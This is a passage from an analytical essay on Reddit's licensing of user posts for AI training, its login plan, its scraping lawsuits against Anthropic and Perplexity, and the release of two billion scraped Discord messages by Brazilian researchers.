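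On the July call an analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI the following year. He answered that "the range of outcomes is wide" and said other companies also wanted the data, for different uses and at different scales. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said Reddit was talking to its partners, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Besides fees, Reddit wants chatbots to credit it visibly and send people to the site.

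Reddit's shares fell 21% the next day, their worst day ever. The Straits Times attributed the fall to the lack of new AI deals, but licensing brings in at most about 5% of revenue, so lost fees alone seem too small to explain it. One analyst on the call blamed weak user growth in the United States. eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* mentioned both the dispute with Google and the falling traffic from it. Google buys Reddit's data and also sends it many of its readers, which makes bargaining awkward for Reddit. But StockStory suggests that Google also has reason to sign again, partly to keep the data from its competitors.

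By the end of October, Reddit had apparently still not announced a renewal, though it had announced something else that affects everyone who reads the site.

### The plan to require logins

On 29 October 2026 Huffman wrote that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". For two decades almost anyone had been able to read almost everything on the site without an account. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter, about 60%, were logged out. Reddit has since stopped publishing that breakdown.

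Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) describes a plan by Reddit to require people to sign in to see most content. Tests will begin outside the United States, in countries Reddit hasn't named. Fischer reports that the company was still deciding what to leave open. The homepage will stay readable without signing in, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for.

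Huffman gave four reasons: a better experience for users, a better advertising business, safety regulation, and protecting Reddit's data. On the last, he wrote that the "vast majority" of unauthorised copying happened through logged-out pages, but gave no figures. Figures Wong gave Fischer support the advertising reason. Logged-in users are about five times as active, and over 80% of the money Reddit makes from its audience comes from them and from the app.

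The decision is hard to separate from Reddit's falling search traffic, although Huffman did not include that on his list. The number of visitors search engines sent to Reddit fell by an average of more than a million each week in October, and the company warned that daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year. A login screen drives away passing readers, but Reddit loses fewer of them this way when Google is already sending fewer.

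For readers, the change would mainly end browsing without an account. Someone who finds a thread about recovering from back surgery could read it, but might have to log in to browse the rest of the subreddit. Reddit won't require real names, and its app will have an incognito mode that doesn't save what someone reads to the account's history. Still, someone who doesn't want any company to connect them with a medical condition has more reason to hesitate to log in than someone comparing graphics cards.

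If Reddit required a login, researchers who collect public pages without an account would have to register or use the API, with its limits. Archives would have more trouble, because the crawlers behind Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's record of old web pages, visit as logged-out readers. Reddit had already moved to block most automated crawlers in mid-2024. In August 2025, CJR reports, it also blocked the Wayback Machine from most of its pages because AI companies could scrape the archived copies. A login requirement would add a technical barrier where there are now rules that a crawler can ignore. It would also make it harder for a journalist to prove what a thread said before its author edited it.

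A company could still get around the barrier by copying text from search results, as Reddit accuses the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms of doing. It could also register free accounts, but it would then have accepted the user agreement, and Reddit could trace and close the accounts.

### Whether licensing is a better way to get the text

Huffman argued for licensing in the October post on the grounds that commercial deals let Reddit decide what buyers may do with the data and how they present it. Reddit made a similar argument when it sued Perplexity. According to SDNY Blog's *Reddit Sues Perplexity AI and Data Scrapers*, its complaint states that commercial use requires "an express agreement with guardrails in place" to protect the company and its users. Unlike an anonymous scraper, a licensee is identifiable and bound by a contract, and it probably gets a notice when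 someone deletes a post.

This is a decent argument, but only Reddit can enforce the contracts. Its users aren't parties to them and can't read them. Reddit and its users both benefit when unlicensed copying stops, but their interests may diverge when a paying customer breaks its contract. If Google kept posts it should have deleted, the people who wrote them would be unlikely to find out, and Reddit would have to decide how hard to press a customer that reportedly pays it $60 million a year.

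The fees help keep the site running, which benefits its users, but none of the money goes to them for what they wrote. Reddit had more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026, so the two reported fees come to about half a cent per item per year. If the fees were split evenly across those items, someone who had written a thousand comments would get only roughly $5 a year, before deducting the cost of paying them.

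Sharing the money equally would do little to answer the complaint that nobody asked users for permission. Some people might happily let a non-profit institute train on their posts for nothing but refuse Google at any price. Reddit's arrangement comes close to the reverse, since a non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI, which used Reddit posts when they were free to download, would struggle to afford a fee meant for Google. Stack Overflow members raised similar objections about consent when that site made a deal with OpenAI.

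Companies that can afford a licence also gain an advantage in search. After Reddit tightened its crawler rules in 2024, Microsoft's search engine Bing stopped showing recent Reddit threads for a time. The contracts aren't exclusive, since Reddit sold to OpenAI within months of selling to Google. Huffman has also spoken of buyers at different scales, which suggests that cheaper licences may exist. But Reddit publishes no price list for AI training, so a small developer can't tell in advance whether it could afford a licence.

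In September 2025 Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites publish their prices and attribution requirements. It borrows from the music industry, where collecting societies license songs on behalf of many writers at once. This approach might eventually help smaller buyers. CJR found that no major AI company had committed to honouring the standard. Any payments would go to websites, and the standard does not require Reddit to pass them on to its users.

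Reddit disclosed in March 2024, days before its shares began trading, that staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had opened a non-public inquiry into how it sold, licensed or shared users' posts for AI training. Reddit said it didn't believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice. A month earlier, the FTC had warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow AI training could be illegal. Reddit could reply that its users had granted broad commercial rights long before, and that it told them about the 2024 revision. But it is unclear whether a clause that few people read, written before anyone was selling posts to train chatbots, gave users fair notice. Neither the FTC nor Reddit appears to have announced whether the inquiry has ended, or how. FTC staff can close an inquiry without publishing their reasons, so the lack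 of an announcement doesn't show whether they found any wrongdoing.

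## Reddit's lawsuits over unlicensed scraping

In 2025 Reddit sued two AI companies that hadn't bought a licence. In June it accused Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of copying posts to train its models. In October it accused Perplexity, whose search engine answers questions in prose and links to its sources, of obtaining posts through Google. Reddit alleges that Perplexity looks up posts to answer questions, not that it trains models on them.

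Reddit would have trouble bringing an ordinary copyright case. In the United States, only a copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement, and Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. An AI company could also argue fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission and has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit wanted to avoid "a pure copyright fight" because it would be harder to win. Reddit instead sued Anthropic under California law and Perplexity mainly under a federal law against bypassing digital locks.

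### Five claims against Anthropic

Reddit's user agreement sets rules for visitors as well as members, and Reddit argues that these rules apply to bots. It alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site 100,000 times and copied posts in breach of the rules. Anthropic mainly argues that Reddit's claims are copyright claims presented as something else.

If Anthropic is right, the claims fail because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", them. Under Section 301 of the Copyright Act, this happens when the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing, and the right claimed under state law is equivalent to one that copyright already gives, such as the right to make copies.

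Courts decide whether two rights are equivalent by looking for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that a copyright claim doesn't require and that changes what the claim is about. Suppose an archive lets visitors read unpublished letters if they promise to leave their cameras outside. A visitor who photographs the letters has copied them, which is a matter for copyright. She has also broken a promise about her conduct in the reading room, and to sue over that, the archive must prove she made the promise. If the archive only accused her of copying the letters on purpose, it would also have to prove her intent, but the claim would still be about copying.

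The table lists Reddit's five claims and the extra element that federal judge Trina Thompson found in each, as summarised in *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

| Claim | What Reddit alleges | Extra element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the user agreement | The agreement limits how visitors may access the site and bans conduct that impairs its systems |
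| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic kept a benefit it should have paid for | Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic interfered with Reddit's property, in this case its servers | Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards |
| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted the contracts between Reddit and its users | Those contracts oblige Reddit to protect users' privacy |
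| Unfair competition | Anthropic used unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Trespass and interference, an unfair advantage, and a false public statement about robots.txt |

On the last entry, Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt files while ignoring Reddit's.

### Why the case went back to state court

Reddit sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, and Anthropic first used the preemption argument to move the case to federal court on 3 July 2025. A defendant can do this if the claims arise under federal law or, in some cases, if the two sides come from different states. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so Anthropic had to show that Reddit's claims arose under federal law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), it argued this for four of the claims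 but not for trespass.

In reply, Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) distinguished ordinary preemption from complete preemption. Ordinary preemption is a defence that a defendant can raise, and may win with, in whichever court has the case. Only complete preemption would have justified moving the case to federal court. It is much rarer and applies when federal law dominates a subject so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim as a federal one from the start.

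Reddit also compared Anthropic to someone who takes books from a bookshop. It argued that whether Anthropic may steal books is a separate question from whether it may train a model on books it acquired lawfully. The questions are separate, but the comparison assumes that the scraping was unlawful, which Reddit has to prove. Anyone could read Reddit's pages for free, so a closer comparison might be a shop that lets people read all day but has a notice by the door forbidding photographs. Whether Anthropic did anything wrong would then depend on whether it was bound by the notice.

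Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order signed on 28 March 2026. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind of material copyright covers, but held that none of the five claims was equivalent to a copyright claim. She also had to follow the rule that a federal judge must send a case back if there is any doubt about whether it belongs in federal court.

The order decides only where the case will be heard, and a court has yet to decide whether Anthropic did anything unlawful. Parts of the order still read like a verdict. Thompson wrote that the user agreement bound both companies and that Reddit "has met its burden of proof" on interference with its users' contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). But she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer.

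At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that Reddit's user agreement allows bots on the site but forbids scraping. He also called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". Anthropic therefore seems to accept Reddit's reading of the agreement but dispute that it ever agreed to the terms. People accept the agreement when they register for an account, but a crawler can read public pages without one. Reddit will probably have to show that Anthropic knew about the terms and that continuing to use the site counted as accepting them.

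### Anthropic's answer in state court

Anthropic raised preemption again in June 2026, this time as a defence. It filed a demurrer, a request to throw out a case because the allegations, even if true, wouldn't amount to a valid claim. According to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), the company argued that Reddit wants to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act, and that Reddit hasn't alleged enough facts to support any of its claims.

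The conflict is presumably over who controls the posts. Copyright law gives that control to the people who wrote them, limited by fair use. If Reddit's user agreement can forbid copying, Reddit gains power over other people's text, and fair use may not limit that power. This argument seems serious to me.

 It is weaker against the claims about server strain and privacy, which don't depend on who owns the text.

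Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the demurrer on 12 August 2026. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) describes nearly two hours of argument about preemption. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. It is unclear whether he has ruled since. Thompson's order gives him limited guidance because she had to resolve every doubt in favour of sending the case back to state court, a rule that doesn't apply to a demurrer.

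Other websites may copy Reddit's approach. *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the March order could encourage more state lawsuits over AI training, since developers collected much of their data in similar ways. Like Reddit, an independent forum doesn't own its members' posts, so contract and trespass claims might suit it better than copyright. The forum would still need records of the crawler's visits and enough money to sue an AI company.

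### The route through Google

Reddit filed its second lawsuit, against Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York. Reddit blocks most unlicensed crawlers but lets Google index its pages, and Google's search results include short extracts from the pages they list. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy scraped these results instead of visiting Reddit.

Google tries to prevent this with a system called SearchGuard, which uses automatic browser checks and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Reddit alleges that the firms got past it by disguising their software as ordinary people. In a passage of the complaint quoted in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Reddit says they accessed almost three billion results pages containing its material in two weeks of July 2025. That figure covers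 all three firms, so it doesn't show how much text reached Perplexity.

Reddit also planted a test post. Reddit says that only Google's search engine could reach the post, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit text from Google's results. But a single post can't show how often this happened, or whether Perplexity ran the searches itself or bought the results from someone who did.

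According to Reddit, Perplexity put the snippets in a database that its software searches when answering questions. A win for Reddit therefore wouldn't settle whether a company may train a model on Reddit posts. It could still affect how developers collect training text, because the law Reddit relies on restricts how people access material, regardless of what they later do with it.

### The law against bypassing digital locks

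The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is a federal law that, among other things, protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. Section 1201 prohibits three things that matter here:

- bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work;
- supplying tools for bypassing such a measure;
- supplying tools for defeating a different kind of measure, which lets people see a work but stops them from copying it or using it in other ways reserved to the copyright owner.

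A measure controls access if, in its normal operation, it requires a visitor to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password on a paid article is one example. Bypassing includes breaking encryption and avoiding or disabling a measure without the owner's authority.

Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), it argued that a long "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing. It said the law against bypassing access controls doesn't make one company liable for another's actions or prohibit buying scraped data, and that Reddit hadn't identified any measure the law protects. SerpApi also argued that Reddit had no right to sue, that snippets are too short for copyright protection, and that a system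 can't control access to pages anyone can read.

### The ruling of 31 July 2026

Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of these arguments. Like Kahn, he had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true and ask whether they would support a claim, so he didn't find that either company had broken the law. The results below come from Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*.

| Claim | Against | Result | Reason |
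|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing an access control | SerpApi and Perplexity | Survived | Reddit plausibly alleged that both bypassed SearchGuard |
| Supplying tools to bypass an access control | SerpApi | Survived | SerpApi didn't dispute that its tool was designed or marketed for this |
| Supplying tools to defeat copy protection | SerpApi | Dismissed | SearchGuard controls who gets in, not what they do with the text afterwards |
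| Unjust enrichment | SerpApi and Perplexity | Dismissed | Copyright law preempts it |
| Unfair competition | SerpApi and Perplexity | Dismissed | Copyright law preempts it |
| Civil conspiracy | SerpApi and Perplexity | Survived | An agreement to bypass a lock is an extra element |

Engelmayer first had to decide whether Reddit had suffered an injury of its own. He accepted that it plausibly had, partly because Reddit itself wrote some of the posts and partly because it may have lost licence fees. Reddit's licensing deals with Google and OpenAI helped it show this loss, because Perplexity had little reason to buy a similar licence if it could get Reddit's text through SerpApi.

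He also accepted that the scraping could harm Reddit's reputation, citing users' ability to delete their posts. In his view, this ability helps people talk candidly about subjects such as mental health, fertility, addiction and trauma. If nordlys74 had described her back operation on Reddit and later deleted the post, Google and OpenAI should have received a notice of the deletion. Perplexity has no licence entitling it to one, so a snippet about her operation could remain in its database.

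This is the closest either case has come to recognising what users might lose. But the injury Engelmayer recognised is to Reddit, whose users may trust it less if deletion doesn't work. The users aren't parties to the lawsuit, and any damages would go to Reddit.

Engelmayer rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't count as a barrier to access if people can read the same page freely. He compared it to a front door that uses facial recognition to let in residents but not other visitors. The comparison favors Reddit, since a home is private and Google shows its results to almost anyone with a browser. Still, the legal definition depends on whether a visitor must go through some process to get in, and it doesn't require that process to keep most people out.

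He was also not persuaded that snippets are too short to protect. The rule against copyright in short phrases covers names, titles, slogans and the like, of up to about four words, while Reddit's snippets can run to several sentences. A snippet containing only "defrost sensor" might not qualify for copyright, but Reddit needed only some of its snippets to qualify.

Perplexity's "daisy chain" argument failed because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself and chose their settings. That would make Perplexity a user of the tool, not just a customer buying finished data. If the evidence later shows that SerpApi ran the searches and only delivered the results, Perplexity's defence will look much stronger.

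Judges disagree about whether Reddit's state-law claims are preempted. In California, Thompson had held that bypassing safeguards was an extra element that saved Reddit's unjust enrichment claim from preemption. Reddit cited her order in New York in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), but Engelmayer dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims there, holding that bypassing safeguards didn't make them anything more than complaints about copying. He ruled less than two weeks before the demurrer hearing in San Francisco. His ruling doesn't bind Kahn, but it supports Anthropic's position on at least some of the claims. It matters less for Reddit's contract and privacy claims, since Reddit made no such claims in New York.

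Reddit's case against Perplexity was still open in November 2026, when Perplexity dropped its attempt to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it. Reddit had objected because the firm used to represent Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Why Google lost and robots.txt didn't count

Google had also sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, which Google built, but a federal judge in California dismissed its DMCA claims in July 2026. Reddit, which only benefits from the system, was allowed to continue its case. Google's claims failed because an access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google doesn't own most of what appears in its results. It told the court that it had licences, but didn't describe terms that would show the owners had authorised it to control access.

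Reddit pointed to the rights users grant it in the user agreement, and to terms in its contract with Google that restrict how Google uses posts and require it to guard against unauthorised access. Engelmayer held that copyright owners don't have to approve a particular access control measure, as long as they have broadly authorised such measures. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with clear, detailed licences are in a stronger position to sue. An independent forum that lets Google index its pages without a contract would probably struggle to rely on SearchGuard in the same way.

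Such a forum can't rely on robots.txt either, at least under the DMCA. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and PCMag, accused OpenAI of ignoring the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's websites. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in the same New York court as Engelmayer, dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman, this was the first such ruling in a copyright case about AI. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the files and reach the page without supplying anything or going through any process.

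Ziff Davis tried again with a more detailed complaint, which alleged that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore them. Three days after his first ruling, Stein refused to allow the new version. He reasoned that even if those allegations were true, a robots.txt file has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. SearchGuard is different because it challenges visitors whether or not they cooperate.

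A login page would probably be treated like SearchGuard, since a visitor must supply information to get through. If so, Reddit's plan to require logins for most of its content could also strengthen its position in future lawsuits, though pages that people reach from a search engine will stay open. Robots.txt may still matter under state law. In the California case, Reddit cites it as evidence that Anthropic made a public promise and broke it, an argument that doesn't require the file to block access.

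### The case for leaving public pages open

Two days after Reddit sued Perplexity, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that the lawsuit threatens the open internet. His most basic objection is that Reddit doesn't own most of the posts. The user agreement may let Reddit license them to Google, he says, but that doesn't entitle it to sue over its users' copyrights. He also finds it bizarre that Reddit is suing over the scraping of a website owned by another company, which isn't a party to the case.

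Reddit replies that the DMCA lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, whereas ordinary copyright law restricts lawsuits to owners and exclusive licensees. It argues that Congress deliberately left that restriction out of the DMCA. Reddit also says it owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote, and in the way it selects and arranges everyone else's. Engelmayer agreed that the right to sue extends beyond copyright owners.

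Reddit has the better legal argument so far, but Masnick's point about ownership still matters to whether the lawsuit protects users. Even if Reddit had written 100,000 of the site's 27 billion posts and comments, that would be only one in 270,000. Almost all the text at stake belongs to users, whom Reddit didn't have to consult before suing, and some of them may be happy for Perplexity to quote them.

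Masnick also argues that Perplexity is a kind of search engine, since it usually links to its sources, and he considers it normal for one web service to build on another. A link credits the writer and lets readers see the rest of the thread. It is less help to someone who has deleted a post, since the link may lead to an empty page while the answer still repeats the text. Reddit's complaint, however, is about how Perplexity obtained the text, and a search engine that crawls with a site's permission has no technical barriers to bypass.

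The wider danger is that website owners could use CAPTCHAs to restrict copying that would otherwise be legal. Masnick accepts that scrapers can burden websites, but says there are often technical ways to deal with abuse. If a historian wrote a program that got past a CAPTCHA to save search results about a forum that was closing, her copying might well be fair use. Yet federal appeals courts disagree about whether bypassing a digital lock is illegal when it has no connection to copyright infringement, so her program could be legal in one part of the country and illegal in another. Engelmayer left that disagreement unresolved because he thought Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection anyway.

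## The publication of two billion Discord messages

Fifteen researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil copied text from Discord to release it for free, unlike the companies in Reddit's lawsuits, which copied text for their own products. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 2,052,206,308 messages from 4.7 million users on 3,167 servers, posted between May 2015 and December 2024. The researchers replaced the usernames but left the messages almost unchanged.

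### How the team chose the servers

Discord runs a directory called Discovery, where people can find servers and read some of the conversation before joining. It lists only servers that have at least 1,000 members and follow certain rules, including one against graphic or sexual content. To get a complete list, the team searched the directory for every combination of letters and digits up to four characters long, roughly 1.7 million searches. By 17 November 2024 they had found 31,673 servers. They didn't have the computing power or storage for all of them, so they picked a tenth at random and copied their messages between 17 December and 2 January.

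The collection reaches back to 2015 because Discord shows newcomers the old messages in a server's open channels. It lacks messages that members had deleted by the time of copying and servers that had closed or left the directory, so the early years contain only conversations from communities that lasted. Because the servers were drawn at random, the sample should still resemble Discovery as a whole, an advantage over picking servers by topic, which makes it hard to tell how typical they are. The sample is a much weaker guide to the small servers where friends talk among themselves.

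English was the main language of 1,705 servers, followed by Spanish with 144 and French with 136, while 507 had no recorded language. Games were the dominant topic, with about 12% of the servers using "minecraft" as a keyword and 11% using "roblox". Both games are popular with children. People on gaming servers also discuss other subjects, and the researchers mention conversations about mental health, politics and online dating.

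Bots wrote 364 million of the messages, nearly 18%. The busiest bot, which runs poker games in virtual reality, posted 3.7 million. Anyone training a model on these files would probably want to remove the bots' messages first.

### What the masking changed

The team saved every field that Discord's API supplies. Each message came with its author, the time, any edits, the message it replied to, reactions, mentions of other members and details of attached files. The table shows how the researchers handled the parts most likely to identify someone.

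| Detail | In the published files |
|---|---|
| Username | An invented name, the same one every time |
| User and message IDs | A 12-character code calculated from the original |
| Display name | Removed |
| User IDs inside a message | Replaced with the matching code |
| The rest of the message | Unchanged |
| Time of posting | Unchanged |
| Server name and ID | Unchanged |

As in the Italian forum data, each person's messages remain linked, even across servers if the sample includes more than one they posted in. This lets researchers study how a member's behaviour changes.

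If nordlys74 had asked about her heat pump on one of these servers, the files would show a new username in place of hers. Her phone number and the mention of her back operation would remain, as would "hi nordlys" if the installer had typed it by hand, because the software searched the message text only for numerical IDs. Dolma's builders did search for phone numbers and email addresses.

A simpler problem is that the original messages may still be on Discord with the real usernames beside them. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026), a study of the official server of the virtual-reality game VRChat, acknowledges that a reader could trace a post to its writer by searching Discord, as long as the post stays public. The Discord Unveiled files make such a search easier because they include the server's name and the time of each message.

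The codes may also be weak. Aquino and colleagues don't mention using a secret key to calculate them, and without one, anyone who repeats the calculation on the same ID will get the same code. They do acknowledge that no method can guarantee anonymity in data with this much context.

### Whether the messages were public

The researchers defend the ethics of their collection mainly by arguing that the servers were open. They took messages only from groups "explicitly considered public according to Discord's terms of use", which every user accepts on joining. They also say they masked identities, explained their methods and followed the practice of earlier studies. In a checklist attached to the paper, they answered "yes" to whether they had discussed how they obtained consent, though that discussion seems to consist of the point about Discord's terms. They answered "NA" (not applicable) to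 questions about risks to participants and approval by an ethics board.

This argument shows that strangers could read the messages, but it is a much weaker defence of republishing them in bulk, because people can expect strangers in a chatroom without expecting a permanent, downloadable transcript. 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* makes this objection, noting that Discord has no universal search and feels far less public than Reddit or Twitter. Discord also accepts users from the age of 13, and many of them are children and teenagers. It is hard to believe that a 15-year-old who joined a server to share Fortnite jokes meaningfully agreed to have those messages republished.

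Other researchers have used similar reasoning to justify studying Discord messages but have not released them. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) examines cybercrime communities on servers that required an invitation link. The links appeared on public search sites, so the researchers judged that members expected less privacy than they would in a closed group, and that the study needed no formal ethics review. They nevertheless masked details identifying people and communities, altered the examples they printed, and stored the messages on a machine isolated from outside access, where they can still delete them if they misjudged what members expected.

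Aquino and colleagues could reply that science works better when others can check and reuse the data. Discord also gives researchers few alternatives. In its assessment *Discord*, NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found no API for studying public posts in Brazil, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The laboratory concluded that independent research on the platform's content was infeasible under those conditions. This lack of access is a serious problem for anyone studying how well volunteers moderate servers full of teenagers. It is a good argument for giving researchers access, but that doesn't require making the data available to everyone.

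### Discord's rules and the permission to read

The team also wrote that it had "adhered strictly to Discord's API guidelines". This claim is difficult to reconcile with Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024), which took effect five months before the copying began and forbids developers to mine or scrape any content on Discord's services. Developers may use data from the API only as needed for the stated function of their app. They may not sell it, build profiles of users from it, or try to re-identify people whose details Discord has disguised.

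Another rule bars developers from training AI models on message content obtained through the API unless Discord expressly permits it. A server's administrator can't give that permission, even if every member agrees, and Discord doesn't promise to ask members before giving it. The policy therefore allows Discord to license messages for AI training, as Reddit did with Google.

Discord's *Developer Terms of Service* (2024) also restrict sharing. Developers may pass data only to a contractor, to someone a user has chosen, or where the law requires it. They must delete data when they no longer need it for their app, and when Discord or the user asks. A public archive can't satisfy these terms because its makers can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

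To read messages, a bot needs an administrator's permission, and its developer must declare the kinds of data it will receive, which Discord calls "intents". Message text falls under a privileged intent with its own review policy, and Discord can require developers to submit an app for approval when it reaches a certain size or requests particular data. Discord also requires bots to respect a user's decision to block them.

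Nothing in *Discord Unveiled* suggests that the team asked 3,167 administrators to admit a bot. Discord's own app also fetches messages through the API, so a program using an ordinary account can request whatever that account can see. A Discord spokesperson gave a matching explanation in Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, saying that "user accounts accessed Discord servers that were discoverable and widely accessible" and copied data without permission. The spokesperson acknowledged that the researchers had tried to protect people's identities, but said they had still broken the rules and that Discord was investigating.

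The data came through Discord's API, as the researchers said, but access to an API does not by itself give permission to use the data this way.

### The reaction, and where the files went

The paper attracted wide attention in May 2025, after 404 Media reported on it. Some moderators and members were alarmed, partly because another Discord search tool appeared around the same time. Gizmodo doubted that the masking would work if someone pieced together a series of messages. Others replied online that anything posted in public is public. Researchers were uneasy too. Greenhalgh (2025) wrote in a post that he would once have found the project interesting, but that he had built his career on methods uncomfortably close to surveillance and didn't love that.

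The full download was 118 gigabytes compressed. A sample expanded to about seventeen times its compressed size, so the whole collection would probably fill around two terabytes. It was available on Zenodo, a repository where researchers share data, until a notice there said downloads were "temporarily suspended" at the request of the programme chairs of ICWSM, an academic conference on social media to which Aquino had submitted the paper. One person in an online discussion soon reported finding a copy elsewhere. It is unclear whether the official download has reopened.

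People who get the files second-hand may never have accepted Discord's developer terms. The bans on re-identification and AI training are contractual, so Discord might struggle to enforce them against someone who never used its API. Aquino and colleagues added their own condition that people use the data under "appropriate terms of use", but unofficial copies can easily circulate without it.

Searchcord, which a programmer had built from a different set of messages, also alarmed users in May 2025. 404 Media reports that it showed chat histories without masking the names. For someone worried about an employer or a former partner, a searchable site like this is probably a more immediate threat than a huge research archive, because almost anyone can use a search box and the archive takes some technical skill.

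Spy.pet, a service that 404 Media exposed in April 2024, sold access to Discord messages without disguising anyone's identity. It collected the messages by placing bots in servers, including some that weren't public, and also recorded which voice channels people joined. 404 Media reports that the service claimed to cover about 14,000 servers before Discord banned many of its accounts. The figure fell to 12,000 and then to zero, and the website went offline about a week after the first report. Discord said it was considering legal action.

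Discord could disable Spy.pet because the service depended on live accounts. The Brazilian team had finished copying by the time anyone complained, so banning its accounts would have changed little.

### From Discord to a model

Because general web crawls largely miss Discord, its text has to reach developers through someone with an account, or from Discord itself.

Rumours that Discord would feed its users' messages to an AI spread in March 2023, when the company changed its privacy policy on the same day it announced AI features, including a chatbot and automatic summaries of conversations. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no evidence for the rumours. Discord said that the OpenAI technology behind the features could not be trained on its users' data. This statement covered only one supplier in 2023 and didn't rule out Discord training its own models or licensing messages to another company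 later.

Aquino and colleagues suggest that people could use their dataset to build chatbots for particular subjects. *DISCO* (2022), a dataset of programmers' Discord conversations, also mentions virtual assistants and chatbots among its possible uses. Aquino and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of hate speech that adolescents wrote on Discord, which could help developers build software to detect such speech.

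These proposals don't show that anyone has trained a model on Discord messages. GPT-2's and Dolma's developers described how they used Reddit, but there is much less public information about the use of Discord conversations. Developers may rarely use them, but most commercial developers disclose so little about their data that it is hard to tell.

DiffusionDB is a better-documented collection, though it contains more instructions to a machine than conversation. In August 2022, people could try Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions called prompts, by typing a prompt into its official Discord server, where a bot replied with the images. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) copied these exchanges that October with a tool for exporting Discord chats. They published 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share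 models and data.

The legal basis for reuse was unusually strong. Stability AI, which ran the server, required users to give up their copyright in prompts and images, and told them that anyone could use the images for any purpose. Wang and colleagues treated acceptance of these terms as consent. They didn't notify users or seek an ethics review. They replaced usernames with codes and offered a form for removing images and prompts.

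By giving up copyright, a writer lets others copy her prompts, but she may not want strangers to connect them all. The codes that replace writers' names make that possible, as they do in *Discord Unveiled*. Stability AI also couldn't waive Discord's ban on scraping, some form of which dates back to at least 2020. The terms didn't cover people mentioned in the prompts. More than 65,000 images came from prompts naming Donald Trump, and some users had asked for sexual images of female celebrities, whom the codes don't protect.

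Wang and colleagues proposed using the prompts to train an autocomplete tool and the images to train detectors of faked pictures. Their data sheet, a standard set of questions and answers about a dataset, records no existing uses, as would be expected of one written for the release. Discord text was ready for training within about ten weeks of people typing it, under a licence that let any developer use it without telling anyone. The release doesn't document any model trained on it.

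### What a model can infer about a writer

Someone can use a language model to draw conclusions about the people in these collections, even if no one trains a model on them. Researchers first tested this thoroughly on Reddit comments.

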